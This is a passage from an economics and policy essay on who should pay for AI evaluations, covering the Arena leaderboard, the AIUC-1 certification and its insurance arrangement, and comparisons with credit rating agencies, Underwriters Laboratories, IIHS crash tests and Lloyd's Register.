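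Fresh votes don't help if the public gets a different model from the one voters rated. In April 2025, Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 Maverick entry turned out to be an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard operator's statement that Meta should have made this clearer and that the operator would update its rules.

Repeated testing can also teach a developer what the judges like. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. The objection to the size of the gain is fair, but a developer with more of the voters' questions presumably still has some advantage.

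Arena has since changed its rules. In its 2025 reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Its April 2026 policy requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it will release is identical to the one it tested (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

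These changes address luck and substitution more than selective disclosure. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private testing, perhaps at three versions at a time. In its reply, Arena adopted neither proposal and defended publishing results only for models the public can use.

### Choosing the agent and the auditor in AIUC-1

AIUC-1 gives developers a similar choice over which agent to submit. Schellman says a company with several agents typically begins with the riskiest. That is sensible, but a company could begin with its safest agent instead. The certificate could then mislead buyers who assume it covers the agent they are buying, even if the test has no error.

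The 2026 revisions seem to narrow the discretion only in part. According to a wiki page, *AIUC-1*, the first-quarter update changed 26 requirements and added a scoping questionnaire based on what an agent can do. If the answers determine which requirements apply, a developer will find it harder to avoid the controls for, say, an agent that can send payments. But the developer still chooses which agent to submit, so a buyer still has to compare the agent and version named in the certificate with the one on offer.

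Developers can also choose between auditors. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited, and Sensiba now offers the certification too. Sensiba says the auditor works with the client throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. An auditor that wants more of this work could become more lenient, particularly on controls that require only a policy document.

However, a developer doesn't get a new set of attacks by hiring a different auditor, because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. AIUC's quarterly retests should also catch some systems that first passed by luck, provided that a developer can lose its certificate for failing one. Developers have more opportunity to shop outside AIUC-1, among certifiers that use other standards.

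### Competing with an evaluator that bears no losses

Loss-linked revenue could make this competition harder for the evaluator that has it. Suppose two evaluators charge the same fee. One has a stake in insured losses and keeps its pass mark at 75, while the other has no stake and sets its mark at 72. The weak system from the earlier example has a 16% chance of passing with the first evaluator and a 34% chance with the second.

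The stricter evaluator may be glad to lose that customer, but good developers also have a reason to leave. A system that deserves an 80 passes 84% of the time with the stricter evaluator and 95% of the time with its rival. If buyers treat the two certificates as equivalent, both developers should choose the lenient evaluator. The strict one then has to lower its bar or lose most of its business. A stake in losses gives it a reason to hold the bar but doesn't attract applicants.

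This is why the fourth condition, that developers cannot turn to an evaluator whose revenue isn't tied to insured losses, is so hard to meet. Short of no longer letting developers choose their evaluator, the most direct remedy is for buyers to value the insured certificate more.

If each developer applies to only one evaluator, the good developer will choose the strict one as long as its certificate is worth at least 12% more than the lenient one's, which makes up for the lower chance of passing. The weak developer would need it to be worth more than twice as much. Between those figures, good systems go to the strict evaluator and weak ones to the lenient evaluator, so buyers can learn something from which certificate a developer has. The figures depend on the example, but in general a strict test reduces a weak system's chance of passing by a larger proportion than a good system's.

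Insurance could provide the extra value. If a carrier offers cover, or a better price, only to systems with the strict certificate, developers that need insurance can't get the same benefit from the lenient one. Large business customers could also require both the certificate and the insurance policy in their contracts. The advantage would disappear if carriers accepted either certificate, or if customers asked only for "AI certification".

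Government schemes could have the same weakness. If a certificate from any IVO in Connecticut's pilot helps a developer equally in court, the law gives no advantage to an IVO that bears losses. If a developer could also apply to all five IVOs in turn without disclosing its failures, it would be in the same position as the developer with five evaluators and a 58% chance.

Investors in the CDO market accepted lower yields for a second AAA rating, but neither agency had to repay anything when the deal failed. Willingness to pay for more assurance is therefore not enough. A buyer that wants an insured certificate would also have to ask what the evaluator loses after a claim and check that the policy covers the agent the buyer is about to use.

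## When buyers pay for the evaluation

Buyers can stop paying for a rating once it proves unreliable. An investor deciding whether to lend to a company gains nothing from hearing that a weak borrower is strong, so an agency funded by investors' subscriptions should want to catch weak borrowers early. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, a theoretical paper, supports this reasoning. In its model, investor-paid ratings are as informative as possible about the borrower because better information raises investors' trading profits.

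It matters both that issuers stop paying for ratings and that investors pay instead. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, disputes the common assumption that ratings would become accurate if issuers no longer paid for them. Without the issuer's fee, an agency has less reason to inflate a rating, but it may also have no particular reason to work hard on it.

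### How investor-paid ratings have performed

Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that charges subscribers. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to spot borrowers at risk of default. Some of that delay is deliberate, since Moody's tries to avoid changes it might have to reverse. Moody's still lagged after Cornaggia and Cornaggia controlled for this. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers by risk more accurately, placing those that later defaulted nearer the bottom.

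But the two agencies differ in more than who pays them. Rapid Ratings runs companies' audited accounts through software and has no contact with the companies. In a 2009 comment to the SEC, Rapid Ratings blamed conflicts of interest on issuers' fees, but also on personal relationships, confidential information and consulting work. Any of these could have slowed Moody's down, as could its reliance on analysts' judgment.

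Egan-Jones, another agency that investors paid, has a more mixed record. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared its corporate bond ratings with those of three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and either similarly or less accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and less often downgraded bonds by several steps at once. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither payment model produces stricter or more accurate ratings.

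Investor-paid ratings may do more good by exposing other agencies' mistakes. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...?*, studied how S&P's rating of a company changed after Egan-Jones began to cover the same company. The sample was 588 companies and about 12,000 observations between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study. Xia estimated each company's risk of default with a standard model and checked how closely S&P's ratings followed it. The relationship was weak before Egan-Jones began its coverage, but S&P's ratings were about three times as responsive to changes in risk afterwards. Share prices also fell more when S&P downgraded a company, which suggests that its downgrades gave investors more new information.

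S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones gave the lower rating, so it was not simply copying its new rival. Xia's explanation is that Egan-Jones's coverage made S&P worry more about its reputation. In the inequality for rating inflation, a sceptical second opinion raises *c*, the chance that investors recognise an inflated rating.

One weakness is that Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. If it tended to start covering a company when investors were already worried about it, S&P might have been paying closer attention anyway. Xia used three further methods to address causation. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* also supports the idea that Egan-Jones had found real inflation in S&P's ratings. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones rated lower were riskier on several measures.

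Becker and Milbourn found the opposite when Fitch expanded. Both Fitch and Egan-Jones gave S&P a competitor, but only Fitch could take an issuer's fee away from it. Egan-Jones could embarrass S&P without offering issuers a more lenient alternative. A buyer-paid evaluator might therefore help keep AI certificates honest even if developers still paid for most of them.

### Free-riding

Investors who never subscribed to Egan-Jones also benefited when S&P's ratings improved. They may have benefited from fuller disclosure too, since Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that managers volunteered more bad news about their companies once Egan-Jones covered them. Egan-Jones could not charge for either improvement.

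Ratings are also hard to keep private. A subscriber can pass one on, and other investors can infer it from what subscribers buy and sell. If enough investors free-ride by using ratings without paying for them, the agency can't afford to produce them.

Suppose 100 businesses are considering the same AI agent, and a thorough test costs $100,000. Each business faces a 10% chance of a $1 million failure. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that large companies were having losses of roughly that size. If the test would halve the risk, it is worth $50,000 to each business, or $5 million to all of them. No business would pay for it alone. Splitting the bill would cost each of them only $1,000, but each does better if the others pay and the result becomes known.

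Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, models the same difficulty in credit ratings. Investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings, and investors have a reason to subscribe because those without the ratings tend to buy the bonds that better-informed investors have avoided. But subscribers have to pay before knowing whether a rating will lead to a profitable purchase, and others can free-ride. Issuers and the agencies they pay also adapt to the new competition. In the model, investor-paid ratings therefore never take over the market, and producing them leaves society worse off overall because two agencies now do much the same work. Xia's results suggest that this duplication may be more valuable than the model allows.

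Free-riding doesn't always prevent buyers from paying. Investors pay for most ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, but not for most credit ratings. Lovo and Olivier (2026) try to explain this difference in *Who should pay for ESG ratings?* An AI certificate is harder to fund this way because it is meant to be shown to others. A report that only subscribers can read may bring in more revenue, but it doesn't help end users who never hear of it. Tax funding, which supports the UK AI Security Institute, avoids free-riding because nobody can wait for others to pay.

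A very large buyer might also pay for an evaluation even if its competitors get the result for nothing. A bank that plans to put an agent in front of millions of customers, for example, could find a $100,000 test worthwhile. The test would then reflect what the bank wants to know.

### Buyers who want a lenient rating

The investor who pays for a bond rating is rarely the person whose savings are at risk. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that American households mostly own corporate bonds indirectly, through mutual funds and life insurers. The fund or insurer, which has its own interests, would pay the rating agency.

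Buyers who pay for an evaluation may have a stake in the value of what they already own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment by Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, who asked graduate business students to act as analysts at a rating agency paid by investors. The students saw the output of a rating model and learned whether an important client would gain if the company they were rating did well or if it did badly. They gave higher ratings in the first case and lower ones in the second. The bias shrank when they believed that the company's other investors were sophisticated.

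The experiment's subjects were students, not professional analysts, but a similar situation has arisen at a real rating agency. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for falsely stating that it did not know which way its clients had bet on particular securities. Sean Egan, the agency's founder and main analyst, had received that information in at least three instances.

Regulation gives some investors another reason to want lenient ratings. American insurers must hold some of their own money as capital to protect policyholders if investments go bad, and riskier bonds require more of it. According to Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, a life insurer with $100 million in bonds just above the investment-grade line needs $1.3 million of capital, compared with $4.6 million if the bonds are just below it. An insurer that wants the higher interest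 on a risky bond therefore gains if an agency gives the bond a safer grade.

Fazeli found signs that Egan-Jones accommodated such clients between 2013 and 2015. Among bonds with similar characteristics, Egan-Jones, unlike Moody's, gave better ratings to those with higher yields, especially near the investment-grade line. Higher yields usually mean that the market sees more risk, so careful rating doesn't easily explain this pattern. The link to capital charges is less certain, because insurers can't simply use the highest rating when a bond has several. Egan-Jones is also missing from another account's list of the agencies that insurance regulators accepted in March 2013, though Fazeli includes it in a later list.

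### What insurers did when the rules changed

In *Regulatory Forbearance in the US Insurance Industry*, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) studied what insurers did when a rule change made risky assets cheaper to hold. After the financial crisis, the association of American insurance regulators stopped using credit ratings to set capital charges for mortgage securities without government-agency backing. Instead, it bought estimates of expected losses from two investment firms, PIMCO for home loans and BlackRock for commercial ones. The insurers didn't pay for the estimates, so the study is evidence about what buyers want from an evaluation, but it doesn't test what happens when they pay for one.

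The figures come from Becker and colleagues' 2020 draft. Under the new rules, an insurer's capital charge was roughly the expected loss minus any loss it had already recorded. If PIMCO expected a security to lose 12% of its face value and the insurer had already written it down by 10%, the charge was about 2%. After the crisis, insurers had written down most of these securities by about as much as the expected loss, so they needed almost no capital for them. The rules covered the predicted losses but left little protection against larger ones, which a capital cushion is meant to absorb. By 2010, the change had reduced the industry's capital requirements by more than $18 billion.

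Insurers responded by keeping risky mortgage securities they would otherwise have been more likely to sell. Securities below investment grade rose from 22% of their mortgage holdings in 2009 to 34% in 2015, but stayed at about 5% of their other bonds. Insurers also bought a larger share of newly issued risky mortgage securities. Life insurers accounted for most of the response. The published *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* adds that financially constrained insurers were especially likely to keep downgraded securities.

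The crisis might have changed insurers' demand for mortgage securities for other reasons. To isolate the effect of the charges, Becker and colleagues used the fact that the charges rose in steps. At one cutoff, a tiny increase in measured risk raised a life insurer's charge from 1.3% to 4.6%. Life insurers were 3.4 percentage points more likely to sell securities above that cutoff. An insurer interested only in risk would have treated securities on either side of it almost identically. Property and casualty insurers mostly ignored the cutoffs, perhaps because their capital requirements depend more on the policies they write.

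Policyholders gain little from the extra yield on a risky security and may lose if their insurer fails. Yet insurers owned by their policyholders put about as much of their new investment into mortgage securities as comparable insurers with shareholders did. Formal ownership by the people an institution serves was apparently not enough to change its choices.

The leniency didn't require a dishonest evaluator either. Becker and colleagues checked whether PIMCO's and BlackRock's estimates were linked to the firms' own holdings and trades, and found nothing unusual. The estimates were somewhat generous by design because they ignored lost interest payments, but most of the relief came from the formula that turned the estimates into capital charges. The regulators may have wanted to prevent a wave of forced sales, or large insurers may have influenced them. Preventing forced sales doesn't explain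 why the relief also covered new purchases.

### The certificate on file

A business that buys an AI agent can be in the insurer's position. Its procurement officer may need a certificate on file because company policy requires one, and a strict evaluator could delay or block the purchase. If the agent later gives a customer bad advice or corrupts an employee's work, the officer can show that the company followed its procedure, and the customer or employee has to deal with the result.

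Even a company that thinks carefully about its own costs may want a lenient evaluation. Suppose an agent saves the company $300,000 a year but does $1 million of harm to its customers, and the company bears 20% of that harm through refunds and lost business. The company comes out $100,000 ahead, so it wants the agent to pass, even though its customers would much rather it failed. If the company pays the evaluator, the evaluator will please its client by being lenient, just as it would if the developer paid.

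Having buyers pay for the evaluation should work better where the buyer itself suffers most of the damage. A software firm that lets a coding agent change the firm's own systems has good reason to want a hard test, though its procurement officer may care less about the result than the engineers who would have to repair the damage.

A buyer that wants more than a certificate on file also has to ask what kind of evaluation produced it. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to the model can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Someone who only needs to complete a purchase may accept the lowest level and an old report, even though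 end users get the current version of the model.

### What buyers pay for in 2026

Buyers directly fund little of the AI evaluation that the public can see. Philanthropy, governments or developers pay for most of it. Businesses do pay their security staff or consultants to run tests, but they usually keep the results private, so it is hard to know how much of this testing happens or how strict it is. Buyers may also cover part of a certificate's cost through the price of the agent, but the developer still chooses the evaluator, so the arrangement isn't buyer-pays in any useful sense.

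Large customers have more influence over what developers must show them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with especially strict requirements in areas such as health and defence. This would create demand for audits, but unless the government also selects and pays the auditor, the developer can still shop around for a lenient one.

AIUC-1 works in a similar way. Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC developed the standard with technology and security leaders from many industries, and that business customers' wish to adopt AI responsibly drives the model. Some of these leaders presumably work for companies that buy agents. Buyers can therefore influence both the text of the standard and, through what assurance they will pay for, how hard AIUC tests. But the supporters Labenz named, Cognition, Ada and Intercom, all sell AI agents,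 so their support does not by itself show that buyers set the bar.

The buyers who do take part are also likely to care most about failures that hurt their companies. A security chief is responsible for leaked data and has good reason to insist on tests for it, but may never hear about harm to a customer or the wider public. Documents alone can satisfy some of the AIUC-1 controls on safety and society, where outsiders bear much of the harm. The reason may be that such harms are harder to test for, but a buyer whose customers will use the agent should ask for test results on them too.

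## When insurers pay for the evaluation

An insurer needs certification to be accurate because it pays when the certified system fails. Suppose claims average $200,000 a year on a weak AI agent and $50,000 on a good one. If a lenient evaluator passes the weak agent as good, the insurer might charge $60,000 and lose $140,000 a year on the policy. If an overcautious evaluator fails the good agent, the insurer will charge more than $200,000, and the developer will buy from a rival insurer that charges $60,000. Either mistake costs the insurer money, whereas a developer paying for the evaluation would complain only if it was too strict.

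The evaluator may be a laboratory that many insurers fund together or a firm that one insurer hires for a flat fee. In either case, it bears none of the insured losses, unlike an evaluator on commission. It stays careful because insurers can stop hiring it.

A flat-fee arrangement therefore depends on the insurer noticing leniency, and claims alone may reveal it slowly. Suppose 2% of the systems a careful evaluator passes lead to a claim each year, compared with 4% for a lenient one. With 100 systems, the insurer would expect two claims or four, but a careful evaluator would have four or more in about one year out of seven by bad luck. With 1,000 systems, it would expect 20 or 40, and a careful evaluator would almost never have 40 by chance. An insurer with only a few AI policies would have to recheck some of the evaluator's work to detect leniency.

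Insurers have an advantage over buyers in paying for tests. In the earlier example, no single business would buy the $100,000 test because it was worth only $50,000 to each. An insurer that covered the losses of three of them would save $150,000 in claims. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes a similar point about fire. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbours but gains nothing from their safety, whereas an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from the protection of every house.

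However, an insurer can make money without knowing much about any single customer. Trout, now a research fellow at AIUC, observes that cyber insurance is profitable partly because crude indicators such as company size and sector predict losses well enough in aggregate. Trout finds this reassuring, since even crude premiums would rise as a company deployed more AI. But if a questionnaire about size and sector keeps the whole portfolio profitable, the insurer has little reason to pay for weeks of red teaming. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose scepticism Trout was answering, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that leads developers to reduce their risks.

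Advocates of insurance rely heavily on history. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies electrical goods, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crash-tests cars. Insurers also started Lloyd's Register, a much older evaluator that inspects ships.

### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1892, fire insurers considered refusing to cover the coming Chicago World's Fair, whose plaster buildings contained miles of new electrical wiring. They brought in an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring, and in 1894 he opened a laboratory. Two regional underwriters' organisations gave it "modest support", and its equipment was worth $350, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Some electrical manufacturers also backed it, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016). The National Board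 of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, later became the main sponsor. It put about $300,000 into the company that Merrill incorporated in 1901, according to the Board of Tax Appeals' *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1942).

Manufacturers were paying for tests well before the insurers stopped contributing. The 1901 charter provided for contracts with manufacturers, and by 1916 they paid whether their product passed or failed. Merrill complained about press notices that credited the National Board with large annual contributions, because UL's published accounts didn't support this. Histories differ on whether the insurers' direct support ended in 1916 or 1917.

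Weil writes that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to underwriters. Underwriters did control UL in those decades, but the laboratory seems to have depended on insurers' money for only a fairly short period.

Insurers controlled UL long after they stopped funding it. When the Board of Tax Appeals examined UL's finances in 1942, 13 of its 15 trustees were officers of fire insurance companies, and the National Board held the controlling votes. Almost all the income came from about 3,000 manufacturers. The insurers got the test results free, which was one reason the majority refused to treat UL as tax-exempt. The dissenting opinion stressed that manufacturers had no say over which tests UL ran or how it used the results. By then UL was a developer-pays evaluator controlled by insurers, so classifying it only by who paid the fees would miss the insurers' control.

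There is little sign that UL became more lenient when the insurers' money stopped. Around 1916, about half the products it tested passed. Electric irons went on sale in 1912 and sold well, though early models often started fires. UL did not list one until 1926 (Wernick, *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*), a decade after manufacturers' fees had become its main source of funding. UL also charged for tests whether or not the product passed, which removed the most direct reward for leniency.

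This falls short of the before-and-after comparison that Jiang and colleagues made for S&P. The histories don't include pass rates for the years on either side of the split, and an authorised history is unlikely to include much about weak certificates. UL was issuing 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923, but either more electrical goods or easier tests could explain the increase.

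The clearest later change made UL stricter, and it came as insurers gave up control. In 1968, UL opened its membership to consumer representatives, government bodies and others, and barred any one interest from holding more than a third of the trustees' seats. It soon raised factory follow-up inspections from one a year to four. The federal government was probably the main reason. A national commission held hearings on product safety from 1968 to 1970, and *Governing Safety*, a conference paper on the hearings, reports that many participants doubted private certification could prevent injuries. In 1969, UL also began requiring manufacturers to reimburse it for losses from marking a substandard product. UL therefore inspected more often while reducing its financial stake in its mistakes, which is the opposite of what the loss-linked argument would predict.

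From the 1970s, UL faced more competition and put more effort into pleasing manufacturers, who wanted faster certification. It hired its first sales force in the late 1980s. Underwriters Laboratories presents these changes as better service with no loss of rigour, but offers no measure of strictness that would show whether this is true.

UL's record with asbestos points to a different limit of insurer-funded testing. Merrill's first official test, in 1894, found that an asbestos paper would not burn. UL and the fire insurers then helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. It saved lives in fires, but people later died from inhaling the fibres during mining, manufacture or removal. The fire test was accurate, but fire insurers had no reason to pay for a test of what asbestos did to lungs.

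### The highway safety institute

IIHS is a purer example of insurers paying for the evaluation. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959, and insurers still provide all its support, according to IIHS's *Member groups*. Carmakers pay it no fees, so they can't pressure it by threatening to withhold them. IIHS (2026) announced that its board chair for 2026 is an insurer's chief actuary. Its more than 100 member companies write 94% of private passenger auto liability premiums in the United States, according to IIHS's *Membership*, so few insurers can free-ride.

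The institute's staff do not lose income when a well-rated car crashes, but its funders pay the claims. The funders can also check the ratings against insurance losses by make and model, which a sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute, publishes (IIHS, *Who we are*). AI insurers do not yet have a comparable way to check evaluations.

Even so, carmakers found a way to do well on the small overlap test without also protecting the front passenger. In this test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with a quarter of its width, as it might hit a tree or a utility pole. The impact bypasses most of the car's main front structure. IIHS ran the test on the driver's side, since there isn't always a front passenger. Just Auto reported that after IIHS introduced the test, 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a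 good rating.

IIHS noticed that some cars had reinforcements only on the driver's side, according to *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. It then ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings for the driver. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, did well enough for a good rating, and the others ranged from acceptable to poor (IIHS, *Small overlap gap*, 2016). *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) describes the rating method, which combined damage to the passenger compartment, injury readings from the dummies, and how well the restraints controlled the dummies' movement.

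It would be too strong to say the carmakers cheated, because IIHS said it had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly (*IIHS Reports Poorer Protection for Passengers in Small Overlap Test*, 2016). But a buyer who saw a good rating would probably have assumed it covered the passenger too.

The institute's response is the best evidence in its favour. It published the weakness in its own test, added a passenger-side rating in 2017, and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. By April 2018, five of seven small SUVs in a new round of tests had earned good passenger-side ratings (FenderBender, 2018). Publishing the weakness and tightening the test would have been harder for an evaluator whose clients had just spent heavily to pass the old one. S&P had to win back clients after a costly mistake of its own, and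 it returned with more generous ratings.

The episode suggests that insurers' money can help an AI evaluator correct a narrow test, but won't stop developers from building to one. A developer that knows which attacks an evaluator uses will defend against those first. The evaluator has to keep checking what its current tests leave out, as the passenger side was left out, and somebody has to pay for tests that no customer has asked for.

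Advocates sometimes claim more for IIHS than its history supports. Trout and colleagues say it contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, and note that insurers set it up nearly a decade before the federal government acted. But the institute at first only supported other people's safety work. It became an independent research organisation about ten years later, after Congress had passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Crash ratings may well have saved many lives since then, but they can't explain the fall in deaths per mile in the first half of the century.

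### Lloyd's Register

Underwriters and merchants at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed the society behind Lloyd's Register in 1760. Subscribers paid for its book, which graded ships by the condition of their hulls and equipment so that an underwriter could judge a vessel without seeing it. By the end of the century, a ship's grade depended heavily on its age and where it had been built. Shipowners thought this unfair to well-kept older ships and to yards outside London, and in 1799 they started their own register.

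The test that insurers had paid for was not particularly good. Age and place of construction were easy to record and no doubt helped underwriters judge the average ship, much as company size helps a cyber insurer judge the average customer. But an owner who maintained an old ship well got little credit for it.

The rivalry left both registers short of money, and they merged in 1834. Merchants, shipowners and underwriters got equal numbers of seats on the new society's committee, and shipowners paid fees for surveys of their ships. As at UL, the inspected firms took over much of the cost while insurers kept some control. Surveyors now inspected ships against published rules, an improvement on grading them by age and where they were built.

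But shipowners could also take their business to competing societies, and the new arrangement didn't keep dangerous ships out of service. In the 1870s Samuel Plimsoll, a member of Parliament, campaigned against owners who sent overloaded ships to sea with generous insurance. The insurance gave some of these owners less reason to care whether their ships came back. Parliament required a load line on the hull in 1876, but initially let owners decide where to paint it.

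### Weil's proposal for AI developers

Weil proposed in July 2026 that the government require frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the work planned for IVOs. An insurer could assess the developer with its own staff or hire an independent evaluator, which would answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual conduct rules. It would not have to judge whether a model was safe or a verifier had been too lenient.

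The policy would cover all of the developer's operations for a year at a time. A new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated would trigger a new assessment, but ordinary updates would not. Insurers would charge more where evidence was thin, so developers could lower their premiums by making their systems easier to evaluate. Certification would bring no legal immunity, whereas California's failed SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could add the insurance requirement.

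Weil argues that insurers don't need loss data, only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage. They covered satellite launches before any satellite had a loss history, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. For the most extreme risks, where an insurer could not pay either, Weil relies on other tools.

Under the proposal, the developer chooses an insurer instead of an evaluator, which is an improvement, but it can still shop for a low estimate of its risk. Suppose a developer's true expected losses are $10 million a year. Five insurers each make an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the developer buys from the insurer with the lowest one. On average, that estimate will be about $7.7 million. This is still rating shopping, except that the insurer who wins the customer also pays for the error. Experienced insurers add a margin to allow for it.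 In a new market, an evaluator whose estimates run low could help its insurer win customers for several years before claims showed the estimates were wrong.

Trout expects the biggest AI companies to insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives if outside cover is scarce or expensive. If a captive hired the evaluator, the developer would in effect still be paying for its own evaluation, so a mandate would need to exclude or limit captives. Trout would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the AI companies own jointly, because each company would then help pay for the others' accidents. No single company would control the mutual, but together the companies would still be setting their own certification bar.

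Weil says that bearing risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient. Insurers also need enough capital to pay claims, the insured company has to bear some of the loss, and the law has to require coverage. Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones.

### Codes, courts and visible accidents

UL has succeeded even though manufacturers have paid for its tests for more than a century, which challenges the view that risk-bearing is necessary. Weil's explanation is that the person who buys a toaster is usually the person it might burn, so customers want safe products and manufacturers pay for serious tests to win them. A rogue AI model might instead attack a company that is neither its developer nor its user. Customers would then put too little pressure on the developer, and an insurer that had to pay the victim could add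 the missing pressure.

This is partly true, but much of the pressure on manufacturers came from institutions rather than shoppers. Cheit (1990) points out in *Setting Safety Standards* that cities often wrote UL standards into their building codes, and that large retailers such as J. C. Penney put private safety standards into their purchase orders. In a pamphlet quoted by the Board of Tax Appeals, UL told manufacturers that most underwriters and many public authorities accepted or required its listing. A manufacturer would have needed the label even if its customers had never looked for it. House fires also spread to neighbours, so the buyer was not the only person at risk.

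But a legal requirement doesn't explain why the tests stayed hard. It creates demand for a pass, and in credit ratings that kind of demand arguably made accuracy matter less. Unlike the rating agencies' customers, manufacturers had few alternatives to UL. Many rival laboratories tested products against UL's own standards, so switching wouldn't necessarily get a manufacturer an easier standard.

Courts probably also helped. A 1980 National Bureau of Standards report predicted that growth in product liability suits, along with safety regulation, would increase demand for certification. Cheit compared public and private standards in four pairs of case studies and found that liability law explained private standard-setters' behaviour better than antitrust law did. Liability law didn't always make their standards stricter. Fear of lawsuits also led to vague provisions and made standard-setters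 reluctant to deal with consumers' misuse of products. Engineers' professional norms shaped private standards too. Public standards tended to be stricter, with some surprising exceptions.

Visible accidents also helped UL raise its standards. When a faulty iron sets fire to a house, investigators can often trace the fire to the iron, and UL collected such reports in its newsletter. UL was the most trusted certifier in the country, but in the 1970s its president, Baron Whitaker, said that attempts to make products safer "invariably encounter the resistance of manufacturers" unless accident records tied the injuries to the design.

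IIHS is the best counterexample, because it raised its bar through an award, and no building code or court required carmakers to reinforce the passenger side. Insurers do seem to have made a difference there. But IIHS still relied on car buyers who cared about the award, its funders had a steady supply of crashes to learn from, and nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance.

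Workplace injuries show how insurance and law can work together. Trout recounts that in the 1910s American states made employers clearly liable for injuries, and that insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery was part of the reason. Insurers had a reason to send inspectors because the law had already settled who would pay for injuries. AI developers' liability is much less settled. Even an insurer that wants to be accurate has little reason to fund tests for a harm that no court would make its customer pay for.

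## How an insured loss reaches the evaluator's income

The carrier pays the claims on the AI agents that AIUC certifies, so a loss can reduce AIUC's income only if the carrier pays AIUC less or ends their relationship. AI insurance is new, but insurers have decades of experience using managing general agents (MGAs) on such terms.

### The fee, the premium and the profit share

A developer pays AIUC an annual fee for the certificate and, if it also wants insurance, a premium for the policy. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, reports that the developer buys cover for the three to five risks that worry it most. AIUC designs the policies with traditional insurers, which hold the risk on their own balance sheets.

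An MGA normally keeps a commission out of each premium and passes the rest to the carrier. The carrier uses that money to pay claims and its expenses, and may share any remaining profit with the MGA. For AIUC, only the profit share would fall when claims came in. It would keep the certification fee and the basic commission even if the certified agent failed a week later.

Dattani said on The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC prefers not to carry the losses itself because large insurers have cheaper capital and can spread AI losses across many unrelated kinds of business. He added that customers trust an insurer that has paid claims for centuries. These are good commercial reasons, but the arrangement also keeps AIUC's own possible loss small.

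Dattani also described parametric cover as a way to settle losses sooner. A long court case can delay an ordinary liability claim. Under parametric cover, the insurer and the customer agree in advance on an event and a payment, perhaps $1 million if the agent behaves in a way it was not supposed to. The insurer would then know its losses quickly, and AIUC's profit share could shrink in the same year.

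### What is in force

AIUC now appears to be an MGA, as Dattani said it would be. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC works as an MGA with a licensed carrier, and names Beazley, a British specialist insurer, as one such partner. Mindgard says only that AIUC's pay "may" include a commission that depends on the carrier's results, so the profit share and its size remain unconfirmed.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, announced on 11 February that it was the first company to go live with insurance backed by AIUC-1 (ElevenLabs, 2026). To qualify, its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The policy covers financial losses from invented answers, leaked data and unauthorised advice, according to TBPN Digest.

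ElevenLabs named neither the insurer nor the policy's limit in its announcement. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's claim that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, but ElevenLabs may have bought much less coverage.

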